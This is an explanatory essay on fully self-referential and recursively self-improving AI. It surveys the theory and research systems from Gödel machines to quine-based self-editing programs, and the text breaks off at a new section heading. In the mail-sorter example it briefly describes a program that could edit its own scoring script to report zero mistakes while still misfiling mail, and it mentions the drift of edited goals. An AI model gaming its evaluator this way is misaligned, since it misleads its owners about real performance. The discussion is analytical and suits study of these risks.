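# Fully self-referential AI systems and the case for self-accelerating improvement

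## What it means for a system to be fully self-referential

A fully self-referential AI system can inspect, change and evaluate every part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. Computer scientists have worked on designs for such systems since the 1980s. Nobody has built one that fully meets this definition, but many existing systems meet parts of it, and which parts they meet varies considerably.

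Most machine learning systems don't change their own learning algorithm. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, a learning algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a million such steps, the weights are very different, but the algorithm is still exactly as a person wrote it. If it is slow or bad at some kind of problem, more training won't fix that. As Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, part of the system's learning behaviour is then fixed, and a researcher has to define it.

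This setup has three roles. The task agent does the work that earns a score (here, the network), the improver proposes and applies changes (the learning algorithm), and the evaluator decides how good a version is (the error measure). Evaluators vary the most. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count anything that turns a candidate into a quality signal as an evaluator, including proof checkers, software test suites, language models acting as judges, and human raters. They also include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, since "better" has no meaning until something measures it.

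### A mail sorter that edits its own editor

Suppose a small program, the task agent, uses a list of keyword rules to sort incoming mail into folders for invoices, personal letters and junk. Each evening a script, the evaluator, checks where the owner finally put every message and counts the task agent's mistakes.

A second program now edits the sorter. Every night it reads the ten latest mistakes, writes one new keyword rule, and keeps the rule if the mistake count falls. The sorter improves for a while. Eventually the only errors left come from one sender, an accountant who is also a cousin, whose invoices and personal letters use such similar words that no keyword separates them. The pattern is visible in the error list, but the second program keeps writing keyword rules because it can't write any other kind.

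A mail sorter and the program that edits it can be combined into one program whose editing half can change the whole file, including its own code. On some nights the editing half still adds a keyword rule. On another night it rewrites its own procedure so that it reads the last thousand mistakes, groups them by sender, and writes rules about attachments as well as words. This change doesn't improve the sorting that night. Any gain comes the next night, when the revised editing half does the work, and it can then revise itself again.

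The merged program also carries risks that the pair did not. A bad edit to the sorting rules misfiles a few letters, but one to the editing code can end all further improvement, because the program needs that code to repair the damage. If the scoring script is in the same file, the program can also bring its mistake count to zero by changing how the script counts, while the owner's invoices still end up in the junk folder. Keeping the script elsewhere prevents this, but then the program can no longer change every part of itself.

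Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, which describes a language-model agent that rewrites its own running code, put the same progression into formulas. Write π for the agent's policy, meaning its way of doing the task, and I for the procedure that updates the policy. In a hand-designed agent, π never changes. An agent with a fixed learning procedure follows

πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ), where rₜ = U(E, πₜ).

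Here r is the score that the utility function U gives to the current policy in the environment E. The self-referential agent follows

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g),

where g is the stated goal. The update procedure has gained a time index, so it can differ from one step to the next, and it now appears among its own inputs. U has no time index. It stays the same throughout, and it scores π, never I. A better improver therefore earns nothing directly: its merit shows only in the policies it goes on to produce. That makes improvements to the improver harder to recognise than improvements to the sorter, and the difficulty comes back in every design that follows this pattern.

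### How far "fully" reaches

Kirsch and Schmidhuber define a self-referential neural architecture as one in which the network controls all of its own variables. These include its activations, which any network updates as it runs; its weights, which normally only the learning algorithm changes; and any other numbers that govern how the weights change. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) set a comparable standard for software, requiring that all of a system's software be modifiable. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a task agent and an improver in one editable program. They call a system self-referential if it can analyse, modify and evaluate itself, and reserve "fully self-referential" for an algorithm that could also modify how it scores its versions and how it chooses which version to work on next.

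These definitions differ on whether the system must control its own evaluator. In Kirsch and Schmidhuber's experiments, the network controls all of its own variables, while an outside rule gives more running time to the versions that earn more reward. The network meets their definition but would fail the stricter one, because it cannot change that rule. No experiment will settle this disagreement, because it is about where to draw the system's boundary. The stricter definition is still more useful, because whatever lies outside the boundary decides which changes survive, and a reader who hears "fully self-referential" will assume that nothing lies outside it.

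The label is often used loosely. Yin and colleagues present Gödel Agent as the first fully self-referential agent framework, although its scoring function is fixed and its code cannot change the weights of the language model it calls. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the phrase to a coding agent that edits its own full Python codebase, while benchmark results determine which version does the next round of editing. In these cases "fully" means all of the agent's own code, which is a real but narrower property than full self-reference.

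Self-reference also adds less computing power than the name suggests. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that a network with fixed weights and a large enough memory can reproduce the behaviour of any self-referential network. The fixed-weight network stores the other network's variables in memory and uses its own weights to compute each update, much as an unchanging processor can run a program that rewrites itself. But something outside the network has to choose the fixed weights, usually a learning algorithm that a person designed. To do without that outside algorithm, a network has to be able to change all of its own variables.

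### Self-modification, self-improvement and self-awareness

Plenty of software changes itself without being fully self-referential. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes three levels. The lowest is self-modification, as when a computer virus rewrites its code to evade scanners but still does exactly what it did before. The next is self-improvement, as in a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidate solutions and keeps those that do best on a fixed measure, but does not improve its breeding procedure. Yampolskiy expects such systems to make the easy gains early and then slow down. The two-program mail sorter is at this level.

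The highest level is recursive self-improvement, in which a system also improves its ability to improve itself. Such a system could replace its algorithm with a completely different one several times. Adding resources alone doesn't qualify. In Yampolskiy's example, a system that engineers a faster type of memory would qualify, but one that buys more of the kind it already has would not. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at this level.

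One of Yampolskiy's examples shows that a program can work on itself and still improve very little. An optimising compiler takes source code and produces a faster program that does the same thing. Given its own source, it might produce a compiler that runs 20% faster. A second pass might add 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. The figures are invented, but the gains do run out, because the compiler preserves what a program does, so each pass produces a faster compiler with the same optimisations and no new ones.

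"Fully self-referential" therefore describes what a system can change, while "recursive self-improvement" describes the results of those changes. The merged mail program, for example, could have complete access to its own code and still make its editor worse over a year of changes.

Talk of self-awareness needs more caution. Yin and colleagues use the word for their agent, but explain in a footnote that they mean only that it can read its own code and files. Schmidhuber went further in 2003 and called the Gödel machine "conscious" or "self-aware", in the sense that it can inspect and modify all of its own behaviour. This describes access to code and gives no reason to think that such a machine would experience anything. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) is more careful. It treats "functional self-awareness" as a bundle of system properties to test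 one by one, and declines to infer consciousness from an agent's fluent description of itself. It also mentions a robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built in 2006, which continuously modelled its own body and used the model to recover after damage. A machine can therefore have quite a good model of itself without being able to rewrite the procedure that builds the model.

### The editable boundary

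The editable boundary separates what a system can change in itself from what stays fixed. In the mail example, the boundary at first encloses only the keyword rules. Merging the programs brings the editor inside it, and moving the scoring script into the file would bring in the evaluator. The interpreter that runs the file, the operating system and the processor would still be outside. So would the objective, which is the owner's wish to find letters in the right folders. The scoring script only approximates that wish, and editing the script doesn't change it.

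Zhang and colleagues state that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment or objective. Even the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful, starts on hardware with a hardwired rule for getting from one state to the next. In theory, though, this boundary can move very far. Schmidhuber allowed that the machine might build itself faster hardware from whatever is available in its surroundings, and that it might replace its own objective if it could prove the new one better by the standard of the old one.

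An agent built on a language model can usually modify only part of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes such an agent as a foundation model, which is a large pretrained model that does the reasoning, and a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. The agent can change itself in two ways. It can generate material such as attempts, critiques and ratings, which a training procedure uses to update the model's weights, or it can edit the scaffold directly. The paper's formulas for each method hold the other component constant. Even if an agent rewrites its entire scaffold, it still reasons with a model it cannot alter. Retraining the model on the agent's experience may not give the agent any control over how the retraining works.

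A wider boundary is not necessarily better. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-improving system must stay the same across generations, and suggests the encoded goals and the verification module as candidates. He compares them to stretches of DNA that persist almost unchanged across related species. If its goals could change, the mail program could drift into working on a problem other than its owner's. Most researchers seem to share this caution, or at least act as if they do. Chen and colleagues distinguish "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended work in which the system also changes the criteria. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed are bounded. Their sample leans heavily towards 2026 and includes company research only when companies choose to publish it, so it is a poor guide to the most advanced private work.

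### Origins

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but offered no algorithm for this. Learning programs of the period, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Arthur Samuel's checkers player, changed their behaviour with experience, but their learning algorithms stayed fixed. *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, proposed applying learning strategies to themselves in a system that could examine and manipulate all of its relevant parts. According to its abstract, the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber described, as a thought experiment, a neural network with potential control over all of its own weights, including those that carry out the modifications.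 The Gödel machine followed in 2003.

Schmidhuber (2017) presents this history as a line from Good's "informal remarks" to a series of his own designs. Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, give a broader account that includes Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO had an editable improver of a sort, but it relied on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules by hand. Since 2023 the work has moved to language models. That year Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to code generation and made the optimiser itself the target of improvement. Gödel Agent followed a year later. Earlier systems had to search through raw weights or something close to machine code for useful changes. A language model can propose changes in readable code, which makes the search much smaller.

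## Why a fixed improver limits a system

The second program in the mail example got stuck because it could write only keyword rules. The owner could add a third program that edits the second one. That might deal with the accountant cousin, but the third program has a design of its own, and sooner or later some error will call for a change that it can't make either. Zhang and colleagues base their case for self-referential agents on this difficulty. In steps, the argument goes like this:

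1. A fixed improver can change a system only in ways that its own design allows.
2. If a second improver rewrites the first, the second is fixed in turn, and now its design sets the limit.
3. Adding more improvers moves the limit up again. The regress has no end, and nothing edits whichever improver is at the top.
4. The way out is an improver that is part of the program it edits, so that no separate improver stands above it.

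*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) shows the regress in a working system. A language model proposes new rules for a robot agent, following a "method text" on how to analyse failures and write rules. Another instance of the same model reads what happened and rewrites the method text. The outer loop that runs both instances stays fixed.

The argument overlooks the option of using the same improver repeatedly. *Dalek* (2026) describes Metaⁿ, a system by Kim and colleagues that applies a single fixed improving operation to its input again and again until the results converge. One fixed rule can therefore supply as many levels as a problem needs. Whether the fixed rule still limits the system depends on what "limit" means.

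Saying that a fixed improver "limits" a system could mean that the improver cannot reach some systems however long it runs, that it reaches them too slowly, or that it pursues the wrong aim. Zhang and colleagues use the word in the first two senses. They write in their introduction that the system is confined to the boundaries of its improver's design, which concerns reach, and in their abstract that fixed mechanisms limit "how fast such systems can improve". The evidence for these two claims is very different.

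### Reach: a fixed procedure can try everything

A fixed procedure can be very simple and still try every possible program. Leonid Levin published the standard example, universal search, in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a large number, where multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are correct. The search runs all programs side by side. A program that is l bits long gets 2⁻ˡ of the running time, so short programs get most of it. The search checks every output and stops at the first correct one. If some program of length l would solve the problem in time t, including the check, universal search solves it in time at most 2ˡ · t.

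An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, but it can get the same effect by running them in turn. In Schmidhuber's version in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the search sets a time limit T, runs each program for at most its share of T, then doubles T and starts again. Restarting wastes little time because the last round takes about half of the total.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) makes a remark about such schedules that is relevant to the regress. A cruder schedule gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on. It is slower than the careful schedule by at most a constant factor, although it looks much worse, because the careful schedule is itself a program on the list and the crude one eventually runs it. The same reasoning covers self-rewriting programs, since every self-referential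 improver that anyone could write is also on the list, and the fixed search will run it too.

Universal search needs a quick check, and many problems don't have one. Hutter's own algorithm removes this restriction. It starts from any program that computes the right answer, however slowly, or from a formal specification of the answer, and it runs three processes in parallel:

- One process gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in order. It looks for proofs that some program p computes the same function as the original and finishes within a stated time bound.
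- Another 10% goes to calculating those time bounds for the input at hand, to see which of the proven programs is currently the fastest.
- The remaining 80% goes to running that program. The algorithm gives it a limited number of steps, doubles the limit if it hasn't finished, and switches whenever a faster program turns up.

For an input x, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · τ(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time bound of p, τ(x) is the time it takes to calculate that bound, and d and c are constants that don't depend on x. This holds for every program p that has such a proof, including programs nobody has thought of. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known method takes on the order of n^2.81. If a method that takes n² log n steps exists, and a proof of this exists too, then Hutter's algorithm is already within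 a factor of five of it on large enough matrices.

"Large enough" can be impractically large. The constant c is about 40 · 2^(L+1), multiplied by a term that grows with L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Schmidhuber cites Levin's point that numbers as large as 2^500 are finite only in a mathematical sense.

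The algorithm also ignores any fast program that lacks a proof. Hutter accepts this limitation deliberately, because some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones, and requiring proofs avoids this difficulty. A self-rewriting system that also required proofs would have the same limitation.

The same point applies to neural networks. As discussed in the previous section, Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can emulate any network that rewrites its own weights. The reverse also holds, because a fixed-weight network is just a self-rewriting network that updates some of its variables to the values they already had.

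The proof assumes a "sufficiently large" fixed network without specifying a size. This network can compute everything that the network it imitates can, but it could be far bigger and slower because its memory has to hold all of the other network's variables.

The regress argument is therefore weak as a claim about reach. A fixed improver can make only the changes its design allows, but that design may allow it to write any program. The mail editor's reach was limited, but an editor that could write arbitrary sorting code would not have that limit, even if it could never change its own code.

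### Speed: the cost of not learning how to search

The constants in Levin's and Hutter's results suggest the better version of the argument. Suppose a useful change to a program is a sequence of eight edits, each one of 32 kinds. Each choice takes five bits, so the whole change takes k = 40 bits, and there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible changes. A fixed search that tries a million per second needs up to 13 days.

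Suppose another improver first spends 100 seconds running 100 million trials on small problems that need only a few edits. It finds that helpful changes nearly always use the same four kinds of edit. With four choices at each of eight steps, it has 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations left to try, which takes less than a tenth of a second. Including the practice, it uses about 11,000 times fewer trials than the fixed search. The next similar change takes it another tenth of a second, while the fixed search needs up to 13 more days. The gap also grows with the size of the change. For ten edits, the fixed search needs up to 36 years and the other improver needs about one second.

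What the improver learned might be wrong. If the next change needs a fifth kind of edit, the narrowed search will never find it. The improver can guard against this by giving half its time to the old exhaustive search, which at worst doubles the 13 days to 26, a small delay compared with the possible gain.

These figures are invented, but Schmidhuber measured a real case. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, extends Levin's search to a sequence of tasks. It stores the programs that solved earlier tasks, and it lets a candidate program change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it. One task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. After a week on a personal computer, OOPS had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks.

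Schmidhuber then had the system start with an easier kind of task, writing n ones followed by n twos. It found a general recursive program for this in about 0.3 days, and within a few more days it also found a program that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. The Hanoi program starts with three instructions that make the components of the earlier solution more probable. This raised the chance of finding the complete Hanoi program from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Schmidhuber estimates that it made the search about 1,000 times faster, reducing it from several years to a few days.

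A serious objection to using such cases as evidence for self-reference comes from *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that learns to write programs. The system repeatedly solves some tasks, collects the pieces of code that the solutions share into a library, and trains a neural network to predict which pieces a new task will need. Search time grows roughly as breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each point. The library shortens programs, and the network narrows the choices. After six cycles, DreamCoder could sort a list of numbers with a program of five function calls, found in under ten minutes. In the original language, the same program has 32 calls, and brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

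People wrote DreamCoder's cycle and it never changes, so a fixed improver made this enormous saving. The practising improver in the invented example could also be fixed, since "try small problems and count which edits help" works as a fixed rule. These examples show that an improver should learn from its own searches, which it can do without being able to rewrite all of itself.

Keeping part of an improvement process fixed can make it much slower. Dang and Lehre (2016), in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, prove this for a simple evolutionary search that copies strings of n bits with random errors and favours the better copies. In their problem, the population starts at a local optimum. A high error rate lets it escape, but only a low rate lets it reach the global optimum. With either rate alone, or a random mixture of the two, the search almost certainly takes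 time exponential in n. If each string carries its own error rate and passes it on, the expected time is only polynomial. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) attributes this speedup to the population quickly finding the most effective rate and then keeping it.

Dang and Lehre's scheme still fixes one number, the probability that a copy switches to the other rate. They set it to 1 in 20 for the theorem. If it is too high, the running time becomes exponential again. The problem is artificial, but it illustrates the regress argument well, because a single fixed setting one level above the part that adapts can determine whether the search finishes in a practical amount of time.

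A fixed design can also prevent a search from using helpful information. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a tree of yes-or-no choices 100 levels deep with one solution at the bottom. It has 1,000 markers halfway down, and the solution lies below one of them. A search that finds all the markers and restarts from each one needs about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ steps. Without the markers, it would need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, several hundred billion times more. Standard Levin tree search needs at least 2⁹⁹ steps in the worst case even with the markers, because its rule for choosing what to explore next doesn't take them into account.

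Orseau and colleagues fixed this by designing a new algorithm that can restart from any point. In the best case, q well-placed restarts cut a search of T steps to around q times the q-th root of T. The saving depends on how the restarts divide the work, because in the bound that *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) uses, the hardest subtask determines the number of steps. Here people found the flaw in the search and rewrote it, which a self-referential system is supposed to do by itself.

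*Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (Lu, Towers and Foerster, 2023) uses a very simplified simulation to test how much further levels of improvement add. Each individual is a list of numbers. The first number is its fitness, and in every generation each number increases by the next one in the list, plus some noise. With n numbers after the first, fitness grew roughly as the n-th power of time. In the self-referential version, where the last number was added to itself, fitness grew exponentially.

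This world has no obstacles, so its growth rates are weak evidence about real systems (a later section covers models of growth). Two other results seem more useful. The higher levels bring no benefit if only the best individual survives each generation, so their value depends on the fixed selection rule. And adding levels sometimes made predictions worse on a more realistic task, predicting the next value of a curve. For a sine wave, the average error was 0.00094 with two levels above the prediction and 0.012 with three.

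The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, as a claim about speed. Any part of an improver that can't learn from experience may limit how fast the system improves, sometimes slowing it exponentially, and the designer usually can't tell beforehand which part will. Making the whole improver editable removes the need to guess, but the system may still fail to find the right edit, and a well-chosen fixed improver might do just as well or better.

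Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) go further in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, claiming that improvement within a fixed algorithmic framework "inevitably" brings diminishing returns. This is true of blind search, where each extra bit doubles the computation required. But DreamCoder's framework was fixed, and its searches needed less computation as it learned. The computation needed might eventually have stopped falling, but nobody has shown that this must happen to every fixed framework that learns.

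### Aims: a faster search for the same thing

Universal search stops when the check accepts an answer, and Hutter's algorithm computes whatever function it was given. If the check is wrong, a better improver reaches the wrong answer sooner. Hutter says the theorem is no help with poorly specified problems.

Making the improver editable does not remove this limit. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, notes that the editable improver in Hyperagents does not make every surrounding evaluation or acceptance rule editable. If the evaluator were editable too, the current evaluator would still have to evaluate any proposed replacement, because it would be the only one in place. Even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine evaluates a new objective by the old one, so the original objective governs what replaces it. For most purposes, the system's owner wants to keep this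 limit.

### What the starting point still decides

The initial improver can limit even a system that can rewrite all of its own code. Zhang and colleagues write that their system "is not constrained by its initial implementation", which is fair in principle, since a program that can write any Python code can turn into any other program. But the initial improver proposes the first rewrite, the rewritten version proposes the next, and a change that no version proposes never happens. In the example with 32 kinds of edit, suppose the improver drops 28 of them and also loses the edit that would bring them back. It would never use a fifth kind again, even if it still had full access to its own code.

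OOPS shows how much a system's initial instructions can matter. Its Hanoi search began with 73 instructions, most of which the puzzle doesn't need. Schmidhuber calculated that if the search had begun with only the seven instructions used in the core of the solution, all equally likely, the chance of hitting on the solution would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 13,000 times higher than the chance OOPS reached by learning. But nobody could have picked those seven without already knowing the answer. The order of the tasks also matters, and Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series of practice tasks can take longer than the final task would have taken alone.

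Unlimited computing power doesn't remove this dependence either. AIXI, a theoretical agent also due to Hutter, considers every computable environment it might be in. It gives each one a starting weight, called a prior, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that the bias in the prior can last forever, because the agent doesn't explore enough to correct it. For any computable way of behaving, there is a prior that makes AIXI stick to it as long as the expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. Extra exploration can help, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, but somebody has to build it in or the agent has to come up with it.

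In an agent built on a language model, the starting point includes the model. The robot system described above uses one model to act, to propose new rules, and to improve how it proposes them. If that model tends to miss some kind of mistake, it will probably miss it in all three roles, and adding a fourth level that runs on the same model is unlikely to help.

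## How a program can read and rewrite all of itself

Putting the improver inside the program it edits avoids the regress. But to edit every part of that program, the improver needs the program's complete text, and there seems to be no room for it. Suppose the merged mail program is 5,000 characters long. If it stored its own text as data, the data would fill 5,000 characters, and the code that uses the data would make the file longer. Storing this longer text would lengthen the file again. No finite text can contain an exact copy of itself as one of its parts, because a part is always shorter than the whole.

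A program on an ordinary computer can avoid the problem by opening its own file. A program can also solve the problem without outside help by storing a description of part of itself and computing the rest.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Douglas Hofstadter named quines after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied self-reference. This one, in the programming language Python, has two lines:

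```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text, the template, under the name `s`. Three codes in the template have special meanings. `%r` marks a gap that Python will fill with some value in quotation marks, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap in the template with the template itself and prints the result:

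1. Python prints the opening `s = ` unchanged.
2. At the gap, it prints the whole template in quotation marks, with the codes as they were typed. This completes the first line of the program.
3. It prints a line break and then `print(s % s)`, now with one percent sign. This is the second line.

The program has 39 characters, not counting the line break, and the template has 21. The template is shorter because it has a gap where its own text belongs. The program fills the gap by using the template twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy.

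A program that can reconstruct its own text doesn't have to print it. This version prints the number of characters in its source, which is 67 including line breaks:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

After the second line, `me` holds the complete source. A different third line could search `me` for mistakes or save an altered copy to disk. Each new line must appear twice, once as code and once in the template. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, whose paper on introspection came up in the previous section, point out that this duplication makes such programs fragile. If an edit changes the third line but not the template, the new program will run the new line, but `me` will still contain the old one.

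### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann applied the same idea to physical machines. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations they have produced far more complicated ones. This is puzzling because a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it, plus equipment for following the description, which would make the builder more complicated than anything it builds.

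Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of elementary part. It has three components:

- The constructor, A, builds any machine from a description of it. The description is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, starts A, which builds the machine on the tape. It then starts B, which copies the tape. Finally, C puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

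Together, these three components form a machine D, and a tape I_D describes D. Inserting I_D into D gives a machine E. When E runs, A builds a new D from the tape, B copies the tape, and C puts the copy into the new D, which makes a second E.

The tape describes D but not itself. D's design is complete before anyone writes the tape, which is why von Neumann saw no vicious circle. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that a description that cannot describe itself has to be copied as well as interpreted. The quine both copies and interprets its template.

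The design also allows inherited changes. If the tape describes D plus some extra device F, the machine builds both, and its offspring do too. A change to the tape that turns F into F′ passes to all later generations. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation and noted that most random changes would be lethal. For example, damage to the part of the tape that describes the copier would produce offspring that can't reproduce.

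Von Neumann concluded that a machine must reach a minimum level of complication before it can build machines as complicated as itself or more so. Below that level, it can build only simpler ones. He had no exact measure of complication. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate and modify itself.

### Kleene's second recursion theorem

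The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a more general result in 1938. He showed that for any computation on a program's source code, there is a program that performs it on its own source code. A programmer can therefore write as if the language had an instruction for fetching the source of the program being written. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, calls this imaginary instruction "GetSelf".

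In symbols, let T be any program with two inputs, the text of a program p and an ordinary input x, and let t(p, x) be its output. Then there is a program R such that, for every x,

r(x) = t(⟨R⟩, x),

where r(x) is the output of R and ⟨R⟩ is the source code of R. If T never finishes on those inputs, neither does R. There is also a mechanical procedure for turning any T into its R.

The theorem gives the quine when t(p, x) = p, so that T outputs the program text it receives. The resulting R has r(x) = ⟨R⟩, so it prints its own source whatever the input. For the program that prints 67, t(p, x) is the length of p.

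Hadzilacos proves the theorem by building R from three pieces that run in order. The first piece outputs a stored text, the code of the second and third pieces. The second piece takes any text and puts in front of it the code of a piece that outputs that text. Given the stored text, it adds the code of the first piece, which completes the source of R. The third piece, T, receives this source along with x. The three lines of the second Python program have roughly these roles.

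Kleene first stated and proved his second recursion theorem in two lines of a short paper, according to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010). When some of his students asked how he had found it, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around".

### A program that tests and edits itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this theory to build a program that improves itself in a repeating cycle:

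1. The program reconstructs its own source, e.
2. It runs e on a built-in simulator, f_T, for at most T steps and records what happens.
3. An evaluator, V, turns the record into a verdict, such as a score.
4. A modifier, M, uses the verdict and the old source to write a new source, e′.

In symbols, e′ = M(V(f_T(e))), where each stage also passes the source to the next. The new program then runs and repeats the cycle.

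Their main text derives this program from Hartley Rogers's variant of Kleene's theorem, in which every computable transformation of programs leaves at least one program's behavior unchanged. Applying this variant directly to the four-step cycle would give a program that behaves the same after editing, which is no use for self-improvement. The appendix correctly defines the program as one that outputs its edited version. Kleene's own form of the theorem, with t(p, x) = M(V(f_T(p))), provides such a program.

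The time limit T ensures that the simulation ends, but it also restricts what the program can find out. If the program starts by simulating itself, so does the simulated copy, which can't finish within T steps because recording T steps takes at least that many. The record therefore ends before the copy has evaluated or edited anything. If the mail program sorted its letters first, the record could show how well it sorts, but would reveal little about how well it edits.

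### Which programs it can turn into

The self-editing program has a description and a body, like the quine and von Neumann's machine. The body contains a kernel, which runs the cycle, and a block of settings, which specifies M, V, T and where execution starts. The rest of the body is a payload that can hold anything. After every edit to the body, the program rewrites the description to match.

The completeness theorem states that such a program can reach any source code t through a finite series of self-edits, and that every version before the last still works as a self-editing program. The proof has two stages. In the first, the evaluator accepts everything, and the modifier uses the payload as a counter, stepping through texts from shortest to longest until the payload contains t. In the second, a modifier that always outputs t replaces the whole program with t.

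Counting is too slow to be practical, since reaching a text of 125 characters (1,000 bits) from an empty payload takes about 10³⁰¹ edits. The modifier in the second stage could reach the text in one step from the start, but only because it already contains t. Something still has to find t first, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

The theorem is also weaker than its wording suggests. Once M, V and T are set, each version of the program has exactly one possible successor. If M always returns the source unchanged, the program fits the definition but never changes. The proof chooses M and V to suit the target, so it shows that this kind of program can become any text if it has the right modifier and evaluator. A particular program may still get stuck, like the improver in the previous section that dropped 28 kinds of edit.

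An evaluator that accepts everything obviously can't tell a better program from a worse one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that a real evaluator would decide which of the reachable programs the system actually becomes. Completeness therefore concerns what is reachable and not what is better. (A later section covers their related results that no general method can recognise every improvement and that no rule in the source is permanently safe from editing.)

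### Replacing the part that does the editing

Changing the kernel is the riskiest edit, because the kernel is running while it makes the change. If it overwrites the instruction that it is about to execute, the edit may stop halfway. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore replace it in three steps:

1. **Install:** The old kernel writes the new one into the payload, where it is only data.
2. **Delegate:** The old kernel changes the setting for where execution starts, so that the next run begins in the new kernel.
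3. **Rewrite:** The new kernel overwrites the old one, which is no longer running.

The mail program could replace its editor over two nights. On the first night, the old editor would save the new one in an unused part of the file and mark it as the starting point. On the second, the new editor would run and delete the old one.

The lemma covers "every candidate kernel", but it can't hold for broken ones, because the new kernel takes control after the second step and has to carry out the third. If it can't edit, the process ends there. The procedure prevents a half-written editor from running, but a complete editor can still be faulty. Testing the new kernel before handing over control would reduce this risk, though the test would need to exercise the kernel's ability to edit.

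### When a program needs its own description

The converse theorem is about any finite system that can make whatever edit it chooses to any part of itself, leave the rest unchanged, and still be able to do this afterwards. It has two assumptions:

- **Self-containment:** The system gets no part of its own code from outside.
- **Directedness:** The system works out each edit itself, from its current source and any outside information such as a reward. Random damage and edits by somebody else don't count.

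Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that under these assumptions the system must have a body, a description of that body, and something to read and expand the description. Their proof considers an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the system must output its entire source. It can't store a literal copy of the source, because a part can't be as long as the whole, and it can't get one from outside. It must therefore generate the source from a shorter description.

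The first step of this proof assumes that the system makes every edit by writing a complete new version of itself. A program that changes itself in place can make the empty edit by doing nothing, and it can overwrite one character without copying the rest. So the result is more convincing for systems that build full successors, like von Neumann's machine, than for self-modification in general.

The self-containment assumption also rules out most practical systems. In Python, a program can usually read its own source with `open(__file__).read()`, and a coding agent can open its own files without needing a quine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang object that such an agent depends on something outside itself. That is true, but a Python quine also depends on an interpreter it doesn't contain, so how self-contained a system is depends on where one draws its boundary.

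They also conjecture that, in their formal model, only systems with this structure can keep modifying themselves recursively, but say that having it doesn't guarantee better performance. The theorems give limited support to the idea of a threshold for AI. They show that self-reference doesn't logically prevent a system from editing all of itself, but not that today's self-improving systems level off because they lack a complete self-description.

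### Access to a model's own weights

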